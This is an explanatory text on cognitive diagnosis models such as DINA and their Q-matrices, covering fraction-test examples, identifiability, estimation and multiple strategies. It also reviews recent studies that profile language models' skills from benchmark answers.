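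Gu and Xu prove that estimating the slip and guess rates and the share of solvers with each profile requires two conditions beyond completeness. At least three items must require each attribute, and after setting aside one single-attribute item for each attribute, the remaining columns of the matrix must all differ. The six items above meet both conditions. If the three multi-attribute items each required all three attributes, those remaining columns would be identical and the test would fail the second condition.

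Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 people taking a ten-item test that measured two attributes and failed the last condition. Two sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. In one set, the guess rate was 20 percent for both the first and second items, while in the other it was 32 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. More data would not have shown which set was right, because the problem was in the test's design.

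Allowing for a second strategy can make profiles harder to distinguish. For example, the first strategy might need attribute 1 for item 1 and attribute 2 for item 2, while the second needs attribute 2 for item 1 and attribute 1 for item 2. Anyone with either attribute can then do both items, so the test distinguishes only people with neither attribute from everyone else. If the second strategy's requirements for the two items are swapped, each item needs the same attribute under both strategies, and the test separates all four profiles.

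De la Torre and Douglas give a larger example with two strategies and five attributes, which make 32 possible profiles. In one version, the test sorted the profiles into 16 classes. When they reassigned the second strategy's sets of attributes to different items, there were 23 classes. The first version could not distinguish a solver with attributes 1 and 5 from one with 4 and 5, or from one with 1, 4 and 5, but the second could. An assessor can count the classes before anyone takes the test by listing the profiles and working out each one's answers.

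### Ways to build a matrix

Experts usually fill in the Q-matrix by solving each item and noting which skills they needed. Tatsuoka warned that two experts who use different methods may produce entirely different matrices. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* that experts may also overlook steps they do without thinking. Gierl and colleagues found little agreement among researchers even about what an attribute is. To address these problems, Gierl and colleagues recommend choosing the attributes before writing the items, and checking the attributes against recordings of students who think aloud as they work.

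Experts do sometimes agree. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) reports that two teams' matrices for a 30-item physics test differed on only three items. Both matrices had only three attributes, which may have made agreement easier, but broad attributes are less informative. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (Le, Nissen and colleagues, 2026) replaced four skills that the team had earlier used for physics tests with 14 narrower ones. One of the four, "visualization", covered both reading graphs and interpreting diagrams of forces, so a low result did not show which of these a student found hard. However, classification becomes less accurate as the number of attributes grows, and most studies use between three and eight.

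A second approach is to learn the matrix from test results by searching for the table of zeros and ones that best explains who got which items right. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that under the DINA model, the answers determine the matrix only if the matrix is complete and meets further conditions like those above. Even then, the columns have no names, so someone has to work out which skill each one stands for before the skill can be listed on a certificate.

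An assessor can also use *embeddings* to compare the wording of items with descriptions of the attributes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The assessor enters a 1 in the matrix wherever the embeddings of an item and an attribute are close enough. Researchers have built a matrix this way for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The method takes little work, but items with similar wording can require different skills. For example, the problems 4 9/12 − 2 3/12 and 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 look almost the same, but only the second requires borrowing.

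Language models can also fill in the matrix. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tried this with a 26-item test on heat and temperature, using misconceptions as the attributes. The closest match, from GPT-5, reproduced 41 of the 76 ones in the experts' matrix and added 52 others. Yet when the prompt included examples of experts' reasoning, a matrix from GPT-5 predicted the answers of about 614 students better than the experts' matrix did, scoring 0.780 against 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was the best result from several dozen combinations of model, prompt and confidence level, so it probably overstates how well the method works. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also say that better prediction does not establish that a matrix describes how students think.

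### Deriving a matrix from a model's written steps

*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) tested whether a model's written solutions would give a better matrix than its direct judgement. The researchers used 11 of Tatsuoka's fraction problems, an expert reference matrix with four attributes, and the answers of 536 test-takers. In one procedure, each of four language models solved the problems one at a time and labelled every step with the attribute it used. The researchers entered a 1 for an attribute if any step in the solution carried its label. In the other procedure, the model saw all the problems and filled in the whole matrix at once. They repeated each procedure 100 times under each combination of model and randomness setting, which gave 2,000 matrices, and combined each set of 100 by majority.

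The step-based matrices agreed with the reference on 80.9 percent of entries on average, and the direct ones on 87.7 percent, a difference of about three entries out of 44. GPT-4o mini was the only model that did better with steps. The step-based matrices were also less stable, with an average of 41 percent of entries changing at least once over the 100 runs, compared with 25 percent for the direct ones. Zhang, Jin and Xue cite a 2026 study by Kim in which regenerating a matrix with the same model and settings changed many test-takers' profiles, and majority voting did not remove the problem.

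Memory doesn't explain the direct procedure's advantage in general. The problems and their matrix have been in print for decades, so the models could have memorized them, but most of the agreement remained when the researchers changed the numbers in the problems and ran the procedure again. They could not rule out memory for Claude Haiku 4.5 at low randomness.

Written steps let a reviewer see why an entry is in the matrix. In the step-based matrices that the researchers examined most closely, 29 of the 32 disagreements were attributes that the reference included and the model left out. Sometimes the model had done the operation but labelled it as part of another step. In other cases, the reference entry was based on the type of problem, while the model's was based on the specific numbers. For example, the reference lists fraction subtraction for 3 7/8 − 2, although a solver only has to subtract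 2 from 3.

However, the labels did not reliably indicate correct work. On ten altered versions of 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, GPT-4o mini listed all four attributes for eight problems but got only five right. The labels also can't show whether the steps describe what produced the answer.

None of the 2,000 matrices was complete, and neither was the reference matrix, because every item that required simplifying, separating or borrowing also required subtraction. Correcting this requires different test items rather than a better way of filling in the matrix.

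### Finding and correcting errors

Fitting a model to the answers can reveal errors in a Q-matrix. If a row lists an attribute that the item doesn't need, some solvers without it will still get the item right, and the model will count their answers as guesses. De la Torre and Douglas found this with the problem 2 − 1/3. In their matrix for the borrowing strategy, the problem required separating the whole number from the fraction, as well as subtracting, borrowing and converting a whole number to a fraction. The estimated guess rate was 17 percent. It fell to 6 percent when they also allowed for a second strategy using improper fractions, in which a student writes 2 as 6/3 and subtracts without borrowing. They suggest that students had used this second strategy, or that separating was never necessary.

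A missing attribute can instead raise an item's slip rate, because solvers who seem to have every skill the item requires get it wrong. In the same data, the matrix listed only basic fraction subtraction for 3/4 − 3/8, although this was the one problem that also required finding a common denominator. Its estimated slip rate was 28 percent, the highest on the test, and the model poorly predicted its relation to other items. De la Torre and Douglas recommend adding an attribute for finding a common denominator or dropping the item.

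A high guess rate may also mean that an AI system is using a shortcut. A system that recalls a published answer gets the item right without the listed attributes, as does a student who uses a sound but unlisted method. If the cause is a shortcut, an assessor who deletes attributes from the row until the guess rate falls is treating the shortcut as the skill. It is better to find out how solvers got the item right and add a row for their strategy if it is sound.

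Statistical procedures can search the whole matrix for entries to add or remove to improve its fit to the students' answers. Two such procedures flagged three entries in the reference matrix that Zhang, Jin and Xue used. Two of those entries listed simplifying as a skill an item required, and the language models had left one of them out of 16 of the 20 combined matrices and the other out of 18. An expert has good reason to reconsider an entry when the students' answers and the models' solutions both count against it.

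Statistically derived changes to the mapping still need review. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, such changes would make at least six physics items require all three attributes instead of one. A wrong answer to one of these items would no longer show which attribute was missing. Le and colleagues had experts draw up the first version of their physics matrix, then refined it by checking how well the DINA model fitted 24,394 sets of answers, until the matrix stopped changing.

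Good fit alone isn't enough to show which matrix is right. One of the step-based matrices in the fraction study, from DeepSeek v4 Flash, differed from the reference on eight entries but fitted the answers about equally well. Yet when Zhang, Jin and Xue estimated profiles with each matrix, only 64 percent of the test-takers received the same profile from both. An assessor choosing between two such matrices can write new pairs of items that differ only in the disputed attribute. If the disputed attribute is borrowing, for example, and solvers who lack it do equally well on both items of a pair, the item whose entry is disputed probably doesn't require borrowing.

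## Estimating mastery from right and wrong answers

Because of slips and guesses, a solver's answers rarely match a mastery profile exactly, so the assessor has to work out how probable each profile is, given the answers.

### The DINA model

Under the DINA model, the chance that solver $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P(X_{ij}=1\mid\alpha_i)=(1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}.$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha_i$ is the solver's mastery profile. As before, $\eta_{ij}$ is 1 if the solver has every attribute the item requires and 0 otherwise. The slip rate $s_j$ is the chance that a solver with $\eta_{ij}=1$ answers incorrectly, and the guess rate $g_j$ is the chance that a solver with $\eta_{ij}=0$ answers correctly. One of the two exponents is always 0, so the formula gives $1-s_j$ for a solver who has every required attribute and $g_j$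 for everyone else.

For example, 7 3/5 − 4/5 requires a student to subtract fractions, separate the whole number and borrow. De la Torre and Douglas estimated a slip rate of 13 percent and a guess rate of 4 percent for this problem. A student with all three skills therefore has an 87 percent chance of getting it right. A student who lacks only one has a 4 percent chance, the same as a student who lacks all three.

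De la Torre (2009) points out in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* that the guess rate also includes right answers from any strategy that the Q-matrix leaves out.

To get from answers to profiles, the assessor applies Bayes' rule. Let $p(\alpha_l)$ be the probability of profile $\alpha_l$ before the test, and let $X_i$ be all of the solver's answers. Then

$$P(\alpha_l\mid X_i)=\frac{P(X_i\mid\alpha_l)\,p(\alpha_l)}{\sum_{l'}P(X_i\mid\alpha_{l'})\,p(\alpha_{l'})}.$$

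The model assumes that answers to different items are independent once the profile is known, so $P(X_i\mid\alpha_l)$ is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers.

### A worked example

Suppose five items require the same single skill, each with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Before the test, the assessor thinks a system is as likely to have the skill as to lack it. The system gets four of the five right.

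A system with the skill would produce that set of answers with probability $0.9^4\times0.1=0.06561$. A system without it would do so with probability $0.2^4\times0.8=0.00128$. The even prior odds cancel out, so the probability of mastery is

$$\frac{0.06561}{0.06561+0.00128}\approx0.98.$$

The result is fairly robust to the prior. If the assessor had initially thought that only one system in ten has the skill, the result would still be 85 percent.

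This calculation allows for only two possibilities, mastery and guessing. Now suppose the rival is a shortcut that succeeds on 80 percent of items like these. A system using it would give the observed answers with probability $0.8^4\times0.2=0.08192$, and the probability of mastery falls to

$$\frac{0.06561}{0.06561+0.08192}\approx0.44.$$

The answers are the same as before, but they now slightly favour the shortcut.

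The assessor then adds three separating items, on which the shortcut succeeds only 10 percent of the time, and the system gets all three right. The probability of this is $0.9^3=0.729$ with the skill and $0.1^3=0.001$ with the shortcut. Multiplying these by the earlier figures gives

$$\frac{0.06561\times0.729}{0.06561\times0.729+0.08192\times0.001}\approx0.998.$$

A right answer on a separating item multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.1, or 9. On an ordinary item, a right answer multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a wrong answer halves them. A system that kept getting 90 percent of ordinary items right would need about 180 more of them to match the evidence from those three separating items.

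Mistakes on the separating items are just as informative. If a system got one of the three wrong, the probability of mastery would be 88 percent, and if it got two wrong, 8 percent. The calculation also depends on the items being independent. If the three were so alike that any system that solved one would solve them all, they would count as a single item, and three right answers would raise the probability to only 88 percent.

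### Where the slip and guess rates come from

The slip and guess rates were given in the example, but researchers usually estimate them, and the share of solvers with each profile, from many solvers' answers. De la Torre describes a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which starts with provisional rates and uses them to calculate how probable each profile is for each solver. It then re-estimates each item's slip rate from the wrong answers of solvers who probably have the required attributes, and its guess rate from the right answers of solvers who probably don't. It repeats both steps until the rates stop changing.

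He tested the procedure on simulated answers from 2,000 people to 30 items that measured five attributes, with every slip and guess rate set at 20 percent. Averaged over 100 simulated data sets, the estimates were almost exactly right. Slip rates were least precise for items that required three attributes, with a standard error of 3 percentage points compared with 1.5 for items that required one. Only about one simulated person in eight had any particular set of three attributes, so fewer people's slips could be counted.

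The number of profiles doubles with each added attribute, so five attributes give 32 profiles and 31 shares to estimate. To reduce the number of estimates, de la Torre and Douglas assumed that each solver has a general proficiency, and that solvers with higher proficiency are more likely to have each attribute. The simplest version of this assumption requires estimating only six numbers for five attributes. The assumption is reasonable for pupils who have followed the same course.

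### Allowing for more than one strategy

The two-strategy analysis of the fraction problems used what de la Torre and Douglas call the *multiple-strategy DINA model*. It has a separate Q-matrix, with entries $q_{jkm}$, for each of $M$ strategies. It first checks whether the solver has the attributes for strategy $m$, and then takes the largest result:

$$\eta_{ijm}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jkm}},\qquad \eta_{ij}=\max\{\eta_{ij1},\dots,\eta_{ijM}\}.$$

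Here $\alpha_{ik}$ is 1 if solver $i$ has attribute $k$. The rest of the DINA formula stays the same.

On 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student who can only borrow, one who can only use improper fractions and one who can do both all have $\eta_{ij}=1$, so they have the same chance of a right answer. The model estimates whether a solver can use at least one of the listed strategies, but not which one the solver used. That is enough for a certificate if every listed strategy is acceptable. But if an assessor added a shortcut to the list, a system that could use only the shortcut would count as able to solve the item.

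The model lets a solver change strategy from one item to the next, as some of Tatsuoka's students did when a problem required borrowing. It also makes the strong assumptions that solvers always find a strategy they can use and that an item has the same slip and guess rates whichever strategy they choose.

### The test on fraction problems

De la Torre and Douglas compared the single-strategy and multiple-strategy DINA models on 2,144 students' answers to the 15 fraction problems. They also tried NIDA, which assigns slips and guesses to individual skills instead of whole items. NIDA fitted poorly. For over half the items, its prediction of the share of students who would answer correctly was off by more than 5 percentage points, and the largest error was 17 points. Both DINA models predicted these shares closely.

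To choose between models of different complexity, they used several measures, including the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln N.$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the observed answers under the fitted model, $k$ is the number of parameters estimated from the data, and $N$ is the number of students. A lower value is better, and a model with more parameters has to fit the answers better to justify them. The single-strategy model scored 41,873 and the multiple-strategy model 41,889.

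That gap of about 15 comes almost entirely from the penalty for complexity. The second strategy added two attributes, and therefore two parameters, which raised the penalty by $2\ln 2144\approx15.3$. The two models fitted the data about equally well, and the only estimate that differed markedly was the guess rate for 2 − 1/3. The Bayes factor, another measure for comparing models, was about 16 to 1 in favour of the single-strategy model.

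De la Torre and Douglas suggest that one strategy may have been dominant enough to account for the answers, or that the assumption of equal slip and guess rates for both strategies may have been too restrictive. Earlier research on children's arithmetic supports the second explanation because it found different error rates for different strategies.

The students may have used different methods despite this result. Adding a second strategy changes the predictions only for students who can use it but can't use the first, because a student who can use both has $\eta_{ij}=1$ in either model. If most students who could convert to improper fractions could also borrow, the second strategy would hardly improve the fit, even if many of them preferred converting.

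### Assigning each solver a strategy

An assessor who needs to know which strategy a system used can turn to a *mixture model*, which treats the solvers as a mixture of groups that each use a different strategy. De la Torre and Douglas describe a version in which solver $i$ belongs to group $\omega_i$, and each strategy has its own slip and guess rates:

$$P(X_{ij}=1\mid\alpha_i,\omega_i=m)=(1-s_{jm})^{\eta_{ijm}}\,g_{jm}^{\,1-\eta_{ijm}}.$$

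One could then use the answers to calculate the probability that a solver belongs to each group. However, this only works if the solver uses the same strategy for the whole test.

De la Torre and Douglas did not fit this model because they had not settled whether it was *identifiable*, meaning that only one set of values for its unknowns could produce a given distribution of answers. Suppose, for example, that every student has all the attributes for both strategies and the test has two items. The five unknowns are the share of students who use the first strategy and each strategy's success rate on each item. The data are the shares of students who get both items right, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four shares add up to 100 percent, so only three are independent, and many sets of values for the five unknowns fit them equally well. A longer test provides more information,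 but if each item has the same success rate under both strategies, no one can tell from these students' answers which strategy they used.

Later work has solved parts of the problem. Huo and de la Torre (2014), in *Estimating a cognitive diagnostic model for multiple strategies via the EM algorithm*, adapted expectation-maximisation to the multiple-strategy DINA model, so researchers no longer have to assume a single general proficiency. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, give conditions for identifying any model in which each item divides the profiles into those that can do it and those that can't, with one success rate for each group. The multiple-strategy DINA model has this form. One condition is that every item has two separate sets of other items, such that anyone who can do everything in either set can also do that item. This is enough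 to determine all the slip rates. A second condition determines the remaining guess rates.

An assessor can check both conditions before anyone takes the test. If they hold, the data determine the combined share of any profiles that the test can't distinguish. This is useful because real tests seldom have a complete Q-matrix. In one Q-matrix for a 2003 international mathematics test, only three of the 12 attributes had an item that required nothing else. The result for items with two success rates does not cover the mixture model, in which an item with two strategies can have four success rates.

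Ma and Guo (2019), in *Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies*, developed a more general model. Its strategies can require all of their attributes, any one of them, or a combination in which each attribute raises the chance of success. It also describes how solvers choose between strategies. Liao (2020), in *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth*, gives the formula for the choice:

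$$P(m\mid\alpha_i)=\frac{P(X_{ij}=1\mid\alpha_i,m)^u}{\sum_{m'}P(X_{ij}=1\mid\alpha_i,m')^u}.$$

Suppose one strategy gives a solver a 90 percent chance of success and another a 30 percent chance. If $u=0$, the solver is equally likely to choose either. If $u=1$, the solver chooses the better one 75 percent of the time, and if $u=2$, 90 percent of the time. As $u$ grows further, this share approaches 100 percent. Ma and Guo recovered the model's parameters adequately in simulations. However, the estimated probability of using each strategy depends on the assumption that solvers prefer whatever works best for them. A system trained to imitate worked solutions might instead choose the method it has seen most often.

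Liao's own model instead assumes, for simplicity, that a solver's choice of strategy is independent of their ability to carry it out, so a solver may attempt a skill they lack or not use one they have. The model also allows a solver to change strategy between tests, but not within a test.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, fitted a mixture model, with separate slip and guess rates for each strategy, to 528 students' answers to 15 fraction problems. The model assigned 432 students to the first strategy and 96 to the second. But the single-strategy DINA model again fitted best, scoring 5,941 on a criterion where lower is better, against 6,652 for the mixture model and 7,306 for the multiple-strategy DINA model. An assessor should therefore put little weight on the assignment of those 96 students to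 the second strategy.

The mixture model may have been at a disadvantage, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues restricted its slip and guess rates to between 10 and 50 percent. De la Torre and Douglas had estimated guess rates below 5 percent for five of their 15 fraction problems. In simulations with 2,000 solvers and a true guess rate of 10 percent, the mixture model's estimates had an average bias of about 6 percentage points for one strategy and 8 for the other. With 1,000 solvers, the bias increased when the test grew from 20 items to 30. Zhang, Lu and colleagues left open whether the model remains identifiable with more than two strategies.

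Estimation is easier when the assessor already suspects a particular shortcut. Liao describes an older model, by Yamamoto, that puts random guessers in a separate group with its own success rate on each item. Shortcut users could form a similar group. If the assessor can work out in advance which items the shortcut solves, the group's success rates are known, which leaves far fewer unknowns to estimate. The worked example above treated rates of 80 and 10 percent as known in this way.

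### High guess rates as a warning sign

De la Torre and Douglas also simulated what happens when the Q-matrix omits a strategy that people use. They generated answers to a 20-item test from solvers who could use either of two strategies, with every slip and guess rate set at 20 percent. They then fitted the DINA model with only one of the strategies. Many of the estimated guess rates were too high, because the model treated successes with the missing strategy as guesses. Estimates of general proficiency were hardly affected, with a correlation of 0.70 with the true values, compared with 0.72 for the correct model. An assessor who looked only at overall proficiency would therefore have missed the problem.

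Suppose 30 percent of the solvers who lack a skill use a shortcut that works 80 percent of the time, and the others guess correctly 20 percent of the time. The shortcut then raises the apparent guess rate from 0.20 to $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$.

Putting this higher guess rate into the DINA model doesn't fully correct the estimate of mastery. If a system gets four of five items right, with even prior odds and a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.38 gives an 84 percent probability of mastery. Treating shortcut users and guessers as separate groups gives 72 percent. The estimates differ because a shortcut user tends to succeed on many items together, while the DINA model treats a non-master's successes as independent of each other.

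An assessor can compare each item's guess rate with what luck would produce, which is 25 percent for four equally attractive options and close to zero for most free answers. If the rate is much higher, the assessor can add a suspected strategy to the model and see whether the rate falls, as it did for 2 − 1/3. For 3 7/8 − 2 it fell only from 23 to 22 percent, so the improper-fraction strategy doesn't explain those right answers.

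Giving the model more strategies than solvers have causes a different error. When de la Torre and Douglas fitted the two-strategy model to answers from solvers who had only one strategy, a few of the estimated slip rates were too high. The model had classified people as having skills they lacked, so it counted their failures as slips.

A low guess rate doesn't rule out a shortcut. If a shortcut works on nearly every item in the test, test-takers that use it look as if they have the skill, and the model counts their right answers as evidence of mastery. The guess rate rises only when the test also includes items on which the shortcut fails. Test-takers that use the shortcut then get those items wrong, so the model classifies them as lacking the skill and treats their right answers on the ordinary items as guesses.

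## What cognitive diagnosis of language models has found

Several groups have now applied cognitive diagnosis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and a benchmark as the test. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted the DINA model to results on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. From an initial 4,491 models and 1,324 problems, they dropped every model that solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems and every problem that fewer than 5 percent of the models solved, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems.

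### A Q-matrix without experts

A language model first turned each problem and its published solution into an embedding, and a clustering procedure used the embeddings to sort the problems into 28 groups of at least ten. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, described the skill that the problems in each group seemed to require. This gave 28 attributes, such as "Triangle Inequality", "Vector Operations" and "Solve Equations", and a first Q-matrix in which each problem required exactly one attribute.

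Liu and colleagues then used the models' right and wrong answers to revise the matrix. With 28 attributes there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible profiles, too many to consider one by one. Their procedure goes through each model's attributes and the matrix entries one at a time and redraws each at random, favouring the value that fits the answers better. They assumed that each entry in the first matrix had a 90 percent chance of being right. This is a weak constraint, because the answers of all 2,765 models cancel it out if together they are just nine times as likely with the entry changed as with it unchanged.

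In a simulation with 30 attributes, 1,000 problems, 3,000 solvers, and slip and guess rates of 30 percent, the procedure recovered almost the whole matrix. It got 98 percent of the solvers' individual attributes right, but only 61 percent of their complete profiles. Real answers may not follow the DINA model exactly, as the simulated ones did.

In one of the problems whose attributes changed, the equations $x^2+ax+b=0$ and $ax^2+bx+1=0$ share a root, and the solver has to find every possible value of $a+b$ for real $a$ and $b$. If $r is the shared root, multiplying the first equation by $r$ and subtracting the second gives $r^3=1$. Either $r=1$, so $a+b=-1$, or $r$ is a non-real cube root of 1, so $a=b=1$ and $a+b=2$. The first matrix listed only complex numbers for this problem, which the revised matrix replaced with solving equations and finding the range of a function.

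Liu and colleagues defend the change by saying that the solution relies on algebraic manipulation and needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But a solver who considers only real roots will find −1 and miss 2, so the deleted attribute seems necessary, and the range of a function has no obvious role in the solution. Presumably the models that solved this problem also tended to do well on problems with the two new attributes. That helps predict which models will solve it, but it doesn't establish what the problem requires. In notes on other problems, Liu and colleagues call some of the added attributes noise. One example is game theory, which was listed as a requirement for adding up the odd numbers between 500 and 700.

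### Masters that fail half the time

"Mastery" has an unusually weak meaning in these results. Liu and colleagues define $c_j$ as the chance that a model with all the required attributes solves problem $j$, so the slip rate is $1-c_j$. They later report an average $c$ of 0.53 but call it the slipping parameter. Models with all the required attributes therefore fail an average of 47 percent of the time if the definition is right, or 53 percent if the later label is right.

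The figure is probably the slip rate rather than the success rate, because it tends to be higher for problems that fewer models solved (a correlation of −0.88). The models' overall accuracy of 26 percent is compatible with either reading.

On the fraction problem 7 3/5 − 4/5, a right answer multiplied the odds of mastery by about 22 (0.87/0.04). With a slip rate of 0.53 and the average guess rate here of 0.15, a right answer multiplies them by only about 3. A "master" is a model in the stronger of two groups, and an assessor could not certify that it has the skill in any ordinary sense. Slip rates this high may mean that the matrix omits something the problems require, as with the fraction problem that needed a common denominator. Its attributes are mostly topics, and a hard competition problem may also need a long calculation or an unusual idea.

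The average guess rate of 15 percent is also suspiciously high for problems without answer options. Models may have used shortcuts or sound methods missing from the matrix, or the procedure may have misclassified models as lacking the skill when they had it.

### Profiles of model families

Liu and colleagues averaged the estimated probabilities of mastery over all the models built on the same base. Many of the 2,765 models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so their results are not independent. Alibaba's Qwen family had high averages on almost every attribute, mostly between 0.55 and 0.75. DeepSeek's averages varied more, with 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations. Most averages for Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Yi, Mistral and Mixtral were between 0.25 and 0.45. Mistral and Mixtral were noticeably weaker on circles and angles than on most other attributes.

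Newer generations did better in most families, but Meta's LLaMA-2 outperformed the later LLaMA-3 models. Its plain accuracy was also higher, averaging 28.5 percent, compared with between 11.9 and 15.7 percent for LLaMA-3, 3.1 and 3.2. Liu and colleagues don't give a cause, so the explanations here are conjecture. The 5 percent cut-off may have removed most of the weak LLaMA-2 versions and kept a few strong ones. Developers may have fine-tuned more of the LLaMA-2 versions on mathematics. Or the automatic marking may have rejected correct answers from LLaMA-3 versions because of their format, in which case the profiles would show missing mathematical skills where the models had only failed to format the answer as required. An assessor could check by comparing only Meta's original releases and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

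Average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their estimates, but it also means that a buyer who knows a model's accuracy learns almost nothing more from its average mastery. Any new information has to be in the differences between attributes, such as DeepSeek's gap between divisors and vectors. To find out whether those differences are real, one can hold back some problems and test whether a model's mastery profile predicts its results on them better than simpler scores do, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

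### Predicting answers to new questions

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, tested their profiles on unseen questions. They gave 41 models 2,599 mathematics questions from three sets. They listed 35 abilities, of which 22 were areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 were kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing errors. A language model matched the questions to the abilities, and experts checked a tenth of its work. Oddly, no question was matched to "procedure execution", the ability to carry out steps accurately. The researchers estimated the models' abilities with a neural network in which each ability is a number between 0 and 1 and a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success.

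Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from its answers to 90 percent of the questions in a set, then predicted its answers to the rest. They scored the predictions by *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' average AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. When the researchers estimated abilities on one set and predicted answers to another, the averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

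Two simpler methods, overall accuracy and a statistical model with a single general ability, scored exactly 0.500. The profiles' win over them isn't decisive, because these methods apparently could not have scored higher. Each gives a language model the same probability of success on every new question, so it can't rank one question above another. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses the Q-matrix but no information about the individual model, and predicts that a model will do well on the kinds of question most models find easy.

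Zhang and colleagues found that abilities estimated from different sets of questions agreed fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.66. But models that are good at mathematics in general will tend to rank high on every ability in every set, so some agreement would appear even if the profiles reflected only general mathematical ability.

The evidence from finance is weaker. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had experts write 210 questions based on China's accountancy examination, three for each of 70 concepts, and tested 30 models. They estimated mastery with a form of matrix factorisation, which explains the answers and the Q-matrix together through a smaller set of hidden skills. It achieved an AUC of 0.987, against 0.833 for the better of two neural diagnosis methods. These figures measure how well each method reproduced the table of answers. The researchers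 do not mention holding any answers back for testing, and a flexible enough method can reproduce almost any table it has been fitted to. They also did not compare their method with plain accuracy.

Three questions per concept are also too few for a reliable profile. A model with an 80 percent chance of answering any question correctly would get all three right on only about half of the concepts ($0.8^3\approx0.51$). Its profile could look uneven even though it was equally good at every concept.

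The mastery counts are also hard to reconcile with the scores. GLM-4 mastered the most concepts, 40, with an accuracy of 63 percent, while Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k mastered 34 with an accuracy of 84 percent. If GLM-4 had answered every question on its 40 concepts correctly, it would have got only about 12 of the other 90 questions right, which is worse than guessing among four options. It was probably credited with mastering some concepts on which it made mistakes.

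### How much a profile adds

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the comparisons missing from the earlier studies. It used 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, reasoning about stories, and following instructions. GPT-4o mini listed the skills needed for each question, and clustering reduced its 13,276 different descriptions to 100 skills. Three annotators reviewed 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and in 84 percent of them a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. The annotators did not look for skills missing from the list.

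Arda and colleagues compared the models' estimated mastery of each skill with their accuracy on held-out questions that needed it. Among models with the same overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35. Much of that had little to do with the particular skills, because the correlation was still 0.22 after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to skills within each benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.135 when they controlled for a model's accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and to 0.02 when they controlled for its accuracy on 38 subtasks, the categories into which the benchmarks already sort their questions. A buyer who knows a model's accuracy in each category therefore learns almost nothing more from its mastery profile.

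Another experiment by Arda and colleagues comes close to the fairer comparison that Zhang and colleagues lacked. They gave each of 200 new models the average profile of 3,048 others before looking at any of the new models' answers. Predictions from that profile had an AUC of 0.68, which rose to only 0.69 with 7,618 answers from the new model itself. Nearly all the success in predicting individual answers therefore came from knowing which questions are hard for language models in general, and the same may be true of much of the success that Zhang and colleagues report.

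A new model's answers helped predict its score on each benchmark. The average error fell from 9.5 percentage points with no answers to 4.2 with all of them. Twenty questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, reduced the error to 6.1 points, about as much as 100 random questions did.

Naming the skills makes predictions somewhat less accurate but the results more stable. A rival method, IRTNet, describes each model by hundreds of unnamed numbers, and it predicted answers to unseen questions better, with an AUC of about 0.75 against 0.72. But its numbers changed whenever the researchers retrained it. Even after they rotated the results of two runs to match as closely as possible, the average correlation was at most 0.43, compared with 0.96 for the named skills. An assessor therefore can't use IRTNet's numbers on a certificate, because they would mean something different after the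 method was retrained.

### What the profiles can support

These methods are best used to find where a model fails. Kuang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked two financial concepts, and when they checked, it had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. Five auditors then labelled the questions without seeing the original labels, and four of them assigned all six to the same two concepts. Counting the wrong answers for each concept would have found the same gaps, but someone had to label the questions by concept first.

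The labels also show which concepts a benchmark leaves out. Kuang and colleagues found that 101 accounting questions from an existing Chinese benchmark covered only 38 of the study's 70 concepts, while commercial law came up 13 times. A model could do well on such a test without facing a question on the concepts a buyer cares about.

Profiles can also help to choose a model for a task. Arda and colleagues used theirs to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. This gave 65.7 percent accuracy, compared with 61.6 percent for the strongest single model. Another version almost matched the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of its computing cost. Their figures by benchmark suggest that a much simpler rule would achieve a good part of the gain in accuracy. One other model did far better than the strongest one on mathematics and slightly better on science. Using the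 better of those two models on each benchmark would have given 64.1 percent, although that choice depends on already knowing the results.

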